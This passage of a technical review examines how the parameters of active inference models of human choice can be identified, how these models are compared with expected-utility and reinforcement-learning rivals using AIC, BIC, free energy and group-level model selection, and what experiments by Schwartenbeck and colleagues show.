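The formula is a logistic regression with two predictors, the difference in reward probability and the difference in information gain. Their coefficients are 2γλ and γ, so estimating both gives γ directly and λ as half the ratio of the first to the second. If the options are equally informative on every trial, the information predictor is always zero and the experimenter can estimate only the product γλ.

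### Two people with the same product

Suppose Cara has γ = 4 and λ = 2, and Dev has γ = 2 and λ = 4. Cara chooses more consistently and Dev cares more about winning, but the product γλ is 8 for both. The table gives the probability that each of them picks the machine named first.

| Pair of machines | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar Beta(12,8) or familiar Beta(10,10) | 83% | 83% |
| Familiar Beta(12,8) or new Beta(1,1) | 72% | 78% |
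| Familiar Beta(10,10) or new Beta(1,1) | 34% | 42% |

Cara and Dev behave alike when choosing between two familiar machines. A new machine attracts both of them, but it attracts Cara more strongly, because only γ multiplies the information gain and her γ is higher. When a familiar and a new machine are equally likely to pay, the choice between them depends on γ and not on λ.

With 200 such trials, the standard error of the observed percentage is about 3 points, so the gap between 72 and 78 per cent is about two standard errors. It takes about 280 trials for the data to favour the right percentage by 20 to 1 on average, the standard applied earlier to Ana and Ben.

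Trials like these are hard to collect in large numbers because a new option's information gain falls quickly with play. Four plays with two rewards lower it from 0.193 to 0.076, and eight plays with four rewards lower it to 0.048. An experimenter who wants 200 of these trials needs roughly 200 new machines, since one long game with two machines provides only a handful.

Mixed trials of this one kind are also not enough by themselves. Someone with γ = 2 and λ = 3.16 would choose the familiar Beta(12,8) machine over the new one 72 per cent of the time, as Cara does. The mixed trials distinguish Cara from Dev only because choices between familiar machines have already fixed the product γλ at 8.

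In ordinary bandit tasks, reward and information favour different options on most trials. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, point out that people who want rewards choose the better option more often and therefore also know more about it. This makes it hard for the regression to separate the effects of reward and information on choice. Parameters can be similarly redundant in models without expected free energy. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports a correlation of −0.79 between the parameters for value-guided and random exploration in a recovery test for a two-armed bandit.

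### High values are harder

A person who is indifferent between two options has log odds of zero, whatever their γ. Setting the bracket in the formula to zero gives

λ = (I₂ − I₁) / 2(p₁ − p₂)

A person with a λ of 0.84 is indifferent between the familiar Beta(12,8) machine and the new one. Anyone who usually picks the familiar machine has a λ above 0.84, and anyone who usually picks the new one has a λ below it, however erratic their choices are. An experimenter could estimate λ by adjusting how good the familiar machine is until the person picks each machine about half the time.

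This works well for people with a low λ and badly for people with a high one. Someone with λ = 2 is indifferent when the familiar machine is 4 percentage points better than the new one, compared with 2 points at λ = 4 and less than 1 at λ = 10. Telling λ = 4 from λ = 10 therefore requires participants to know the odds more precisely than they are likely to have learned them. Gijsen and colleagues found the same problem in the two-step task, where values of λ above about 3 had nearly the same effect on choices.

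High action precision causes a similar problem. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) examines an expected utility model with a parameter much like γ. In 50 simulated data sets, the parameter was recovered with little bias, but the intervals around the estimates widened as its true value rose. The paper presents the low bias as specific to its design and priors. Reward sensitivity can also be hard to recover. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, it was the worst-recovered parameter, with a correlation of about 0.46 between original and recovered values in one task.

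### What the separation of λ and γ assumes

The formula separates λ from γ only because it fixes the weight on information gain at one. If that weight is instead a free parameter w, the coefficients become 2γλ and γw, which cannot determine all three unknowns. Someone who explores a lot could have weak preferences (a low λ) or put unusual weight on information (a high w), and their choices would look the same either way.

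Some modellers treat the weights as free parameters. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* fits separate weights for reward, reducing novelty and learning the hidden state. Its list of free parameters has no separate action precision, which avoids the redundancy. But a low reward weight could then mean that a person doesn't care much about rewards or that they choose erratically.

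The parameter estimates also depend on how the modeller computes the information gain. Marković and colleagues approximate it by 1/(2ν), where ν is the sum of the two Beta parameters. This is accurate for the familiar machine (0.025 instead of 0.024) but too high for the new one (0.25 instead of 0.193). An experimenter who used the approximation on Cara's choices between these machines would estimate γ at about 3 instead of 4, and λ at about 2.7 instead of 2.

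Leaving the term out altogether is worse. Torresan and colleagues write expected free energy with separate terms for learning the likelihood mapping A and the transition probabilities B. In a bandit task, the unknown reward probabilities are entries of A, so all the information gain comes from the A term. Without that term, the modelled subject can still learn, but the model can no longer distinguish Cara from Dev.

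The T-maze separates preferences from action precision more easily than a bandit does. With wins and losses at +4 and −4, the first move depends only on information and γ, and the move after the cue depends only on the product of γ and the strength of the preferences. Doubling γ and halving the preferences therefore leaves the probability of choosing the indicated arm on the second move at 96 per cent. On the first move, it raises the one-step probability of going to the cue from 30 to 35 per cent and lowers that of staying put from 15 to 9. This supports Schwartenbeck and Friston's view that the two parameters control distinct aspects of behaviour in their task. They still recommend checking how strongly the estimates depend on each other, which is sensible because they showed parameter recovery across several simulated subjects only for precision.

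### Constants, habits and places

Normalising removes any constant added to all the log preferences, so a modeller who estimates separate preferences for a win, a neutral outcome and a loss has only two identifiable numbers. If all three preferences are free, the experimenter's prior determines their overall level.

The usual remedy is to fix the average. In *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles*, Poschl (2026) models people who switch between a few bundles of preferences, habits and action precision, and notes that such control parameters are often hard to identify from data. The 2025 preprint of the paper centres both the preferences and the habits on zero before converting them into probabilities. This loses nothing, since the discarded constant has no effect on behaviour.

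Habits are harder to identify. A habit adds ln(E₁/E₂) to the log odds, which is an intercept in the regression. If one machine is always 10 percentage points better than an equally familiar one, Cara's preference for it adds 1.6 to the log odds on every trial, and so would a habit that made her about five times as likely to choose it as the other machine beforehand. The experimenter can separate the two by swapping the machines' payoffs halfway through, because this reverses the preference but not the habit.

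Swapping the payoffs can't distinguish a preference for a place from a habit of going there. Suppose a T-maze subject likes being in the left arm, with or without the reward. In the model, this raises the log preferences for both left-arm observations by c, which adds γc to the score of entering the left arm whatever the subject believes about the context. A habit of going left with ln E raised by the same γc produces identical choices at every reward probability and after every cue. The predicted choices differ if the model also scores a later observation in the same arm, because the preference then counts twice and the habit only once. That difference depends on how the modeller sets up the planning, so it is weak evidence about the subject.

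### The sceptic and the lukewarm subject

A T-maze subject who rarely visits the cue may distrust it. In the model, this distrust is a distortion of the likelihood mapping A. If the subject believes that the cue is right only 80 per cent of the time, the cue's information gain falls from 0.69 to 0.19, and with one-step scores and γ = 1 the probability of visiting it first falls from 30 to 21 per cent. After seeing the cue, this subject enters the indicated arm 87 per cent of the time instead of 96.

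Another subject trusts the cue completely but has weaker preferences about the arms, valuing a win at +2.5 and an empty arm at −2.5 instead of +4 and −4. This subject also slightly dislikes visiting the cue, with a log preference of −0.5 for both cue observations. Like the earlier subject, this one visits the cue first on 21 per cent of trials and follows it 87 per cent of the time. The two subjects differ only in how they divide the remaining 13 per cent between staying put, staying at the cue and entering the wrong arm, and no experiment of ordinary length would detect that difference.

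An experimenter who fixes A at the announced probabilities will therefore mistake the sceptic for someone with weak preferences. In a clinical study that would be a serious error, since mistrust and apathy call for different treatment. Adding a few trials on which the experimenter announces where the reward is would help tell the two apart. On those trials the sceptic, who wants the reward as much as anybody, enters the correct arm 96 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the lukewarm subject.

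### Wrong beliefs or noisy choices

Someone may also choose the worse option because they have the odds wrong, or because they choose carelessly. Suppose an experimenter announces that one machine pays 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. One person believes these figures and has γλ = 4. Another shrinks every announced probability halfway towards one half, so that 70 and 30 become 60 and 40, and has γλ = 8. Both choose the better machine with log odds of 3.2, or 96 per cent of the time. Their choice probabilities will also match for every other pair of announced probabilities, because the expected log preference is linear in p and the shrinking factor and γλ appear only as a product.

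Choices reveal more when people have to learn the probabilities. A cautious person who starts with a Beta(5,5) belief pulls their estimates towards one half, but less so as evidence accumulates. Suppose one machine has paid out on three quarters of its plays and the other on one quarter. As the number of plays of each machine goes from 4 to 40, the cautious person's log odds of choosing the better machine rise by a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.4 for someone who starts with a flat Beta(1,1) belief. These ratios don't depend on γλ, so an experimenter can separate a strong prior from noisy choice by varying the number of observations.

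Parameters are harder to recover when actions are noisy. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) tests recovery in a model with sensory noise, sensory bias and action noise. When action noise was low, the three parameters were mostly identifiable, with minor interactions. When it was high, the experimenter could no longer reliably recover the sensory parameters. The same is likely to hold for beliefs in a choice task. If patients choose more erratically than controls, the estimates of their beliefs will be worse, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable in the cases where clinicians most want to use it.

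### When expected free energy is just expected reward

If the information gain is the same for both options on every trial, the log odds reduce to 2γλ(p₁ − p₂). This is a softmax on expected reward, the standard choice rule in reinforcement learning, with 2γλ setting how consistent the choices are. If the active inference and softmax models use the same predictions of reward, they give the same probability to every record of choices, so no data from such a task can favour active inference. If λ and γ are both free, any criterion that penalises extra parameters will favour the softmax, because choices depend only on the product γλ and one of the two parameters is redundant.

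Information gain is the same for every machine when the participant sees what all of them would have paid, because the choice then has no effect on what they learn. In a bandit model like that of Marković and colleagues, it is also the same when the participant already knows the odds.

The same reduction happens gradually as λ grows. If λ rises to 80 and γ falls to 0.1, their product is still 8, but the probability of choosing the familiar Beta(12,8) machine over the new one rises to 83 per cent, the same as if information had no value. Reward maximisation with softmax noise is therefore a limiting case of active inference, and a participant who behaves almost that way provides little evidence for the rest of the active inference family.

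Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove a more general version for agents that always take the best-scoring action. They set the preference for each state s proportional to exp(βR(s)), where R is the reward and β measures how strongly the agent wants it. When the agent can observe the state directly, expected free energy is −β times the expected reward, minus the entropy of the predicted states, plus a constant. Dividing by β shows that the entropy matters less as β grows. In the limit it only breaks ties, so the agent chooses the equally rewarding actions with the highest entropy over predicted states. With hidden states, the result still holds if the agent's inference is exact. The agent must also know the transition probabilities.

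For tasks with several moves, the result depends on the planning scheme. Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard scheme maximises reward only when looking one step ahead, whereas sophisticated inference does so over any finite horizon. In the T-maze, a reward maximiser who lets the second move depend on the cue also visits the cue first, without valuing information for its own sake. A participant's choice to read the cue first is therefore not evidence for active inference over expected utility theory.

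Outside the limit, the entropy term makes the model's predictions depend on how the modeller writes down a simple gamble. Suppose the participant knows that one machine pays out 90 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. If the modeller treats the payout as a noisy observation of a known machine, there is nothing to learn, and a person with γ = 2 and λ = 1 chooses the better machine 83 per cent of the time. If the modeller treats "paid" and "didn't pay" as states of the world, as in the equations of Da Costa and colleagues, the less predictable machine gets a bonus for its higher entropy, and the same person chooses the better machine only 70 per cent of the time. Both are legitimate active inference models of the same two machines, but telling participants the odds removes the information term only from the first.

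### Preferences and rationality

All of these confusions arise under the assumption that the person follows the softmax rule, with γ above zero. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour reveals if an observer assumes nothing about how people turn preferences into actions. Their observer is a machine trying to learn what a person wants in order to help them, but the argument applies to any observer.

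Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever converts the reward function into behaviour, errors and biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, namely one that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour anyway. They call this proof trivial. The more surprising result is that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Three strange accounts fit any behaviour perfectly:

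- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person is fully rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants the opposite and always picks the worst action by their own lights.

Each of these strange accounts takes only a few words to specify once the behaviour is known. A sensible account takes more, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours the strange accounts. More behavioural data can't correct this, because the theorem assumes the observer already knows the behaviour completely.

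The argument is open to question because the length of a description depends on the language used to write it, and because Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal support for their conjecture that sensible accounts are complicated. But active inference models include close analogues of the strange accounts. Someone who wants nothing has flat preferences and a habit prior that reproduces their choices. Someone who wants to do exactly what they do has preferences over their own actions. Someone who wants the opposite of what their choices suggest has negative values of both λ and γ. For example, a "negative Cara" with γ = −4 and λ = −2 wants to lose but tends to pick the actions that work against that goal, so she chooses between familiar machines exactly as Cara does.

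Modellers exclude these people by requiring habits to be the same in every situation, preferences to be defined over outcomes, and γ to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions. They are reasonable, and people make similar ones whenever they judge each other's motives. But a paper's conclusion that a patient group has weaker preferences depends on these assumptions as well as on the choices.

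### Designs that help

The right task can still make the remaining ambiguities much smaller. To separate λ from γ, the experimenter can vary information independently of reward, for example by hiding some outcomes. Gijsen and colleagues describe a bandit study by Horvath and colleagues that withheld reward information on some trials and found that people were sensitive to information gain. If participants know in advance that the outcome will stay hidden, neither machine offers any information, and the preference for the familiar Beta(12,8) machine over the new one rises from 72 to 83 per cent for Cara and from 78 to 83 per cent for Dev. The change in the log odds is γ times the difference in information gain, so it measures γ independently of λ. The modeller has to let the participant value winnings they don't see straight away, for example by including the final payment among the observations.

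In the horizon task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, participants play many short games, each with two new slot machines. To control information, the experimenter dictates the first four plays, either two on each machine or one on one and three on the other. The participant then has one or six free choices. After two plays of each, the machines offer nearly equal information, so these games mainly determine γλ. In games with unequal plays, γ also enters separately, and the difference in information comes from the experimenter's design rather than the participant's taste for reward.

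Varying the number of free choices also tests the model. A subject who evaluates only the next move should make the same first free choice whether one or six remain. Wilson and colleagues found that people sought more information and chose more randomly when six remained, so a one-step model could fit both conditions only if its parameters changed between them. Even a well-designed task may not give good parameter estimates. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* compared parameter recovery in three bandit tasks and found it notably worse in the horizon task than in the other two.

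Another approach is to ask participants what they believe. If they report how likely each machine is to pay and how sure they are, the experimenter can compute p and I from the reports and then needs to estimate only λ, γ and the habits from choices. In the T-maze, asking subjects after the cue where they think the reward is would separate the sceptic, who would answer with 80 per cent confidence, from the lukewarm subject, who would be certain. The reports contain errors too, and being asked may prompt people to think harder about the odds.

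Announcing the probabilities similarly tries to do with a real participant what Straub and colleagues did in simulation when they fixed one of two confounded parameters at its true value. But announcing all the odds also removes the information that separates λ from γ. The experimenter can avoid this by announcing the odds for only one of the two machines. The known machine then has no information gain and the unknown one has 0.193, so a person with λ = 2 should be indifferent between them when the known machine pays 55 per cent of the time, and a person with λ = 0.5 when it pays 69 per cent.

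This design can also show that the model is wrong. When the known machine pays exactly half the time, anyone with a positive γ should prefer the unknown one. In one-off gambles, many people instead avoid unknown odds, a pattern Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. No positive values of λ and γ can reproduce this pattern.

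## How predicted and observed actions are compared

A softmax model assigns some probability to every option, so no single choice can refute it. Modellers therefore check how much probability the model assigned to the choices a person made, whether a competing model assigned them more, and whether the model reproduces the patterns in those choices.

### Scoring one person's choices

Suppose a participant makes 200 choices between two options. An active inference model with five free parameters reaches a log likelihood of −110 at its best-fitting values, and a reinforcement learning model with three reaches −114. Dividing by 200 gives a log likelihood per choice of −0.55 for the active inference model and −0.57 for the reinforcement learning model. Exponentiating these gives the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to the chosen actions, 0.58 and 0.57. The geometric mean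 is never higher than the ordinary average of the same probabilities.

Pseudo-R² compares the log likelihood with that of guessing:

pseudo-R² = 1 − L / L(chance)

With two options, guessing gives a log likelihood of 200 × ln 0.5, or −138.6, so the two models score 0.21 and 0.18. In a task with four options, a log likelihood of −110 would score 0.60, so scores are hard to compare across tasks.

The average choice probability has a maximum of 1, but no model can reach it if people choose partly at random. Cara, the earlier example with γ = 4 and λ = 2, picks the better of two familiar machines 83 per cent of the time. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities gives her choices an average probability of only 0.63. As Wilson and Collins point out, the experimenter doesn't know the highest achievable score for a real participant, so a score of 0.58 could be poor or close to the best possible.

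### Penalties for extra parameters

A model with more parameters nearly always fits the same data better. In an extreme case that Wilson and Collins describe, a "model" has one parameter per choice, which simply records what the person did. It fits perfectly and predicts nothing. Two common scores add a penalty for each of the k parameters, with n the number of choices:

AIC = −2L + 2k

BIC = −2L + k ln n

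AIC is the Akaike information criterion and BIC the Bayesian information criterion. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Log likelihood | Average probability | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, no parameters | −138.6 | 0.50 | 277.3 | 277.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 3 parameters | −114 | 0.57 | 234 | 243.9 |
| Active inference, 5 parameters | −110 | 0.58 | 230 | 246.5 |
| One parameter per choice | 0 | 1.00 | 400 | 1,059.7 |

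AIC favours active inference, but BIC favours the simpler model. Active inference has two extra parameters, which raise the log likelihood by 4. This is more than the 2 that AIC requires but less than the 5.3 (ln 200) that BIC requires for 200 choices. If the gain per choice stayed the same, BIC would also favour active inference after about 280 choices.

AIC and BIC disagree because they estimate different things. AIC divided by −2 estimates the log-likelihood the fitted model would give to 200 new choices by the same person, here −115 against −117. BIC divided by −2 approximates the log of the model evidence. The BIC difference of 2.6 means the evidence favours reinforcement learning by a factor of about 3.7, which is weak support.

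Variational free energy, F, gives another estimate of the log evidence, since −F is a lower bound on it. (Some papers call −F the free energy and maximise it.) The complexity term in F penalises each parameter according to how far the data have moved it from its prior. Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010) point out in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models* that a parameter the data leave at its prior adds no penalty, while BIC penalises it like any other.

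For example, take a parameter with a prior variance of 1/4 on the log scale, as in the tutorial scripts described earlier. If the data move its estimate by one prior standard deviation and halve its uncertainty, the parameter lowers the log evidence by about 1.2, compared with 2.65 under BIC. If both extra parameters of the active inference model behaved like this, that model would probably score better. But a much wider prior would increase the penalty and could reverse the result, so free energy, unlike AIC and BIC, depends on the experimenter's priors.

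Cross-validation needs no explicit penalty for model complexity. The modeller fits the parameters to part of the data, computes the log likelihood of the rest, and repeats this until every part has been held out once. In a learning task each choice depends on earlier ones, so it is better to hold out whole games than scattered trials. The method also needs enough data to fit the parameters with some held out.

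No score for comparing models is best for every problem. MBB Team's *Bayesian model selection for group studies*, a guide to a toolbox for fitting models to behaviour and brain data, recommends simulating data from each model and checking which score identifies the model that generated the data.

### From one participant to a group

The simplest way to compare models across a group is to add up each model's log evidence over participants. This fixed-effects analysis assumes that the same model describes everyone, so a single unusual person can decide the result. Suppose the data from 19 people each favour active inference by 1 nat, and the data from one person, who perhaps misread the instructions, favour reinforcement learning by 30 nats. The total favours reinforcement learning by 11 nats, or about 60,000 to 1.

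Stephan, Penny and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian model selection for group studies*, introduced a random-effects method that is much more robust to outliers. It assumes that people may differ in which model describes them, and estimates how common each model is in the population. The calculation goes back and forth between two steps:

1. For each person, work out the probability that each model produced their choices, by combining the model's evidence with how common the model currently seems to be.
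2. Add up these probabilities over people to get a count for each model, and use the counts to update how common each model seems.

In the example, this method estimates that active inference describes about 86 per cent of the population. The exceedance probability, the probability that one model is more common than every other model compared, is above 0.99 for active inference. (Wilson and Collins describe it as the probability that a model generated all the data, which is closer to what a fixed-effects analysis computes.)

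A high exceedance probability doesn't mean that a model describes most people, or describes them well. It can also be high by chance. The protected exceedance probability corrects for this:

protected = (1 − BOR) × exceedance + BOR / K

K is the number of models, and BOR, the Bayesian omnibus risk, is the probability that all the models are equally common. Suppose 10 of 17 people are clearly best described by active inference and 7 by reinforcement learning. The exceedance probability for active inference is 0.76, but BOR is 0.73, so the protected exceedance probability is only 0.57. In the outlier example, BOR is 0.06 and the protected value is still 0.97.

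Adding a model can also change which model fits the most people best. Penny and colleagues describe a group split 10 to 7, like the one above. Suppose the modeller adds a second active inference model, very similar to the first, and it fits four of the first model's ten people slightly better. The counts become 7 for reinforcement learning, 6 for the original active inference model and 4 for the new one, so reinforcement learning now has the highest count.

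Penny and colleagues therefore recommend comparing families of models that share a feature. Grouping the two active inference models again gives 10 to 7. The prior should give each family the same probability. If it gave each model the same probability instead, a family of six variants would start with a 75 per cent chance against a family of two. Families can also group models by whether they include a single component, such as information gain, even if their other components differ.

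Model choice and parameter estimation affect each other, because the group mean used in hierarchical fitting should come only from the people whom the model describes. *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies* (Piray, Dezfouli and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced a method that does both at once. Piray has since argued that many published comparisons had too few participants to be reliable. The size of that problem depends on assumptions about typical differences between models, and *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies*, a commentary on Piray's article, notes that there is little agreement on how to calculate statistical power for such comparisons.

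### What a good score can hide

All these scores are relative, so even if every model is bad, one will still score best. For example, *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, 2017) simulates a learner choosing between two symbols, one rewarded 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, with the probabilities swapped after 15 trials. It then fits two simple models to the learner's choices. The first repeats the previous choice with some probability, whether or not it was rewarded. The second tends to stay after a win and switch after a loss.

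The repetition model had the higher likelihood, even though it does not use rewards, because learners often repeat their previous choice. But when Palminteri and colleagues simulated the fitted models from scratch, without giving them the learner's actual choices, the repetition model could not find the better symbol or adjust to the swap.

The usual likelihood calculation doesn't reveal this kind of failure because it feeds the person's real history into the model before each prediction. To check the model, the modeller has to let it make its own choices, receive the outcomes and carry on from there, then analyse the simulated choices in the same way as the real ones and look for differences.

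A model's failure can also be hard to detect in a static task. For example, no value of γ can reproduce the participant who matches the signals' accuracies by following them on 60, 80 and 95 per cent of trials. Yet with equal numbers of trials per signal, an active inference model with γ as its only free parameter reaches an average choice probability of 0.630, when the best that any model could achieve is 0.633. In simulations from the fitted model, the subject follows the signals on 63, 84 and 92 per cent of trials, relying too much on the two weaker signals and too little on the best one. With a few hundred trials per signal, an experimenter could see this pattern in a plot.

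A model can assign high likelihood to observed choices and still fail to reproduce the behaviour. Wilson and Collins simulated a "blind" learner that ignored which of three stimuli was on the screen, then fitted its choices with a model that used the stimuli. The average likelihood was higher for the blind learner's choices than for choices simulated from the model itself, because the blind learner was less random. Simulating the model with the fitted parameter values exposed the mistake, because the simulated learner performed much better than the blind one.

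Palminteri and colleagues argue that a model which cannot produce an effect of interest should be rejected, whatever its score relative to other models. The rejection stands even if nobody has a better model, whereas a model that scores best is only accepted provisionally. Yet in their survey of about 300 studies, up to 82 per cent of those that used computational models did not report simulations. The criterion is harder to apply when every model misses some effect. In a second simulation, a model that tracked rewards reproduced the swap but missed how strongly successive choices depended on each other, while a model based on past responses missed the swap but had the higher likelihood. In such a case, it is sensible to build a model that combines the two.

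### Checking beforehand that the design can separate the models

Model recovery means simulating choices from each candidate model, fitting all the candidates to each simulated data set, and checking whether the model that produced the data is selected. A confusion matrix gives the probability of selecting each model, given the model that produced the data.

Wilson and Collins tested model recovery with five models of a two-armed bandit task, using 1,000 trials and BIC. Their most complex model, which combined reward learning with a tendency to repeat choices, had the best BIC on only 30 per cent of the data sets simulated from it, while random responding had the best BIC on all of its own. But an experimenter with real data needs the reverse probability, that a model produced the data given that it had the best BIC. If the five models are equally likely beforehand, this is 97 per cent for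 the complex model and only 54 per cent for random responding, because noisy versions of the other models often produce choices that look random. Recovery improved when Wilson and Collins made the simulated choices less noisy, so the range of simulated parameters matters here as much as in parameter recovery.

The most important check for active inference is whether the design can distinguish it from a softmax on expected reward. Suppose participants choose between a machine known to pay half the time and one they have never tried. A reward maximiser is indifferent, while an active inference subject with γ = 2 picks the new machine 60 per cent of the time. If the true model is active inference, BIC will on average favour it only if at least about 120 of a session's 200 choices are like this one. For AIC, about 30 are enough.

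Research on how people combine their senses shows that, without such checks, experiments can fail to distinguish between theories. The standard theory is that people average two cues, weighting each by its reliability, but they might instead use only the better cue. If the cues are equally reliable, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the estimate by 29 per cent compared with using one cue. If one cue has three times the standard deviation of the other, averaging reduces it by only 5 per cent compared with using the better cue, and the theories are almost impossible to tell apart. *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration* (Scarfe, 2022) found that many data points from two of the most cited studies come from conditions where the theories' predictions are this similar. It recommends simulating the whole experiment beforehand, including the observers, the fitting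 and the final statistical test.

### Weaker and stronger tests

The weakest test is how well the model fits the data the modeller used to estimate its parameters. Penalties for complexity make this test fairer, but they only estimate how well the model would predict new data.

Predicting new trials from the same task is a stronger test, because a model that has fitted noise will do badly. Palminteri and colleagues prefer it to the penalised scores because it doesn't require approximating the evidence. But a model that has captured only the regularities of one task can still pass, as would the repetition model and the lookup table that matched the T-maze planner.

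The strongest test is to keep the fitted parameters fixed and predict choices in a new condition. When the reward probability changes, for example, the T-maze planner and the table predict different choices. The test also reveals when a model is too flexible. In the signal task, the model with γ as its only free parameter predicts that the participant who matches the accuracies will follow a new 70 per cent signal on 75 per cent of trials. The model with a separate believed accuracy for each signal fits the old data perfectly but cannot predict responses to the new signal without another parameter.

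Failing the strongest test doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. For example, if the new condition has higher stakes, the person may also concentrate harder, which would change γ. Passing the test is informative only if rival models predict something different.

### What makes a rival fair

Wilson and Collins warn against rival models that are "strawmen", and recommend putting as much effort into fitting the rivals as into fitting the favoured model. A rival to an active inference model should also match it in everything except the feature being tested.

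- **Learning.** Both models should learn in the same way. If one keeps a full probability distribution over each machine's payout rate and the other keeps a single running average, a win for the former may have nothing to do with expected free energy. Gijsen and colleagues gave both of their models the same rule for learning how the task's stages connect, but the models learned reward probabilities differently, and this seems to have contributed to the better fit of active inference.
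- **Noise.** Both models should have the same number of parameters for randomness, and the modeller should consider where it arises. Palminteri and colleagues cite a study in which people categorised sequences of images. One model put the noise in the final choice, as γ does, and the other put it in the inference. Each had a single noise parameter, but only noise in the inference made choices more variable for longer sequences, as people's choices were.
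- **Knowledge of the task.** If the active inference subject knows that the T-maze cue is reliable, the rival should know it too. A reinforcement learner that has to discover this by trial and error will lose early trials for a reason unrelated to how it values information.
- **Biases.** If active inference has a habit prior, the rival needs a tendency to repeat choices or favour one side. Wilson and Collins also show that leaving out a side bias can spoil the estimates of other parameters.

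Even a matched softmax on expected reward may be too weak a comparison model. If people seek information, active inference will predict their choices better, but so might any model with a bonus for uncertain options. Including such a model tests whether people value information in the specific way that expected free energy specifies.

### The cost of a larger model

Adding a parameter to a model that misses a pattern tends to reduce its identifiability (how much we can learn about the parameters from the data), its falsifiability (how easily we can detect that the model fits badly), or both. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (Cademartori, 2023) derives bounds on both properties that tend to worsen as parameters are added, and shows that expansions that protect one property are more likely to harm the other. The bounds may be loose, so these tendencies may not hold for every model.

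Cademartori's simplest example adds a second predictor to a regression that has one. If the two are strongly correlated, the data can't determine how much each contributes, so identifiability falls. If they are uncorrelated, the original coefficient is as well determined as before, but the model can fit more patterns, so misfit is harder to detect.

Adding free parameters to active inference models can reduce either identifiability or falsifiability. Freeing the weight on information gain in the bandit model, as described earlier, reduces identifiability and adds no new predictions. Allowing separate believed accuracies in the signal task can instead make the model harder to falsify. If the modeller knows γ, the choices determine all of these accuracies, but few participants' choices could contradict the model.

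The trade-off weakens if the prior links the parameters. In the signal task, the modeller could assume that a person distorts all three announced accuracies in a similar way, for example by overestimating good signals and underestimating poor ones. The model could then fit the participant who matches the accuracies fairly closely, but not someone who trusts the 60 per cent signal more than the 95 per cent one.

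## Active inference against expected utility and reinforcement learning in human choices

Few studies have fitted both active inference and a rival model to the same people's choices, and some of these comparisons are much fairer than others. The two earliest studies come closest to comparing models that differ in only one respect.

### Do people like to keep their options open?

When people can see what state they are in and know the odds, expected free energy can reduce to risk, the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes. Negative risk is the expected log preference plus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, and without the entropy term it is expected utility. A modeller can therefore test whether people like having several possible outcomes for its own sake by deleting the entropy term and checking whether the model predicts their choices less well.

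Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, tested this by analysing 24 people who played a game of limited offers. Each game lasted four or eight rounds and began with a low offer of 9 to 15 or 29 to 35 pence. In each round the player could accept the offer or wait. Waiting sometimes brought an offer of 80 pence and sometimes lost everything. Over the game, the high offer became less likely and the loss more likely. Participants trained for an hour beforehand, so that little learning remained during the scan.

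Accepting has one certain outcome, whereas waiting can end with the high offer, the low offer or nothing. The entropy term is therefore a bonus for waiting, worth at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The model with this bonus had an exceedance probability above 0.99 against expected utility and explained more variance for 21 of the 24 people. The improvement was small, with an R² of 0.81 against 0.78. The 0.81 is for the whole sample, and individual R² values range from 0.14 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.59.

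People who enjoy suspense or like gambles would also wait longer than expected utility predicts. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest adding a cost of waiting as a future extension, but they did not fit one, and their utilities were linear in money. Some of the fitted values are also hard to read as beliefs. The average estimate of the hazard rate, which sets how fast the risk of losing the offer grows, was 0.41, while the game used 1/22, or about 0.05. If the two numbers are on the same scale, people greatly overestimated the rate even after an hour of practice, yet they still waited more than three rounds on average when a four-round game began with a low offer.

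In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015), twenty hungry students made 300 choices between two lotteries, each containing one to four different snacks, and at the end received a snack from one of their chosen lotteries. In half the choices, the lotteries had nearly the same expected utility but different numbers of snacks. Every snack in a lottery was equally likely, so a lottery with four snacks had an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and a lottery with one snack had an entropy of zero.

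Schwartenbeck and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 participants leaned towards the lottery with more snacks, after allowing for how much people liked the snacks and for the variance of those ratings. In choices where active inference gave one lottery at least a 70 per cent probability of being chosen and expected utility gave it at most 55 per cent, people chose that lottery 75 per cent of the time. When each person's action precision was free to vary, the full active inference model scored better than expected utility for 15 of the 20.

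The scores for individuals make the result less clear than this sounds:

- One person accounts for about two thirds of the total advantage over expected utility.
- Three people significantly preferred *fewer* snacks. A regression with a free coefficient for entropy fits them better too, so the comparison of regressions, with its exceedance probability of 0.99, counts them as evidence for entropy even though they did the opposite of what active inference predicts.
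- When everyone had the same precision, the summed scores of the two models were practically equal, although active inference still did better for 12 people.
- Seven of the 20 precision estimates were at the edge of the permitted range, which Wilson and Collins treat as a warning sign.

A second experiment replaced the snacks with coloured squares, which 19 people saw on a screen but could not eat or keep. They still preferred options with more colours. This removes the obvious utilities, but options with more colours are also bigger and more varied to look at, so the experiment does not rule out that people simply like more items.

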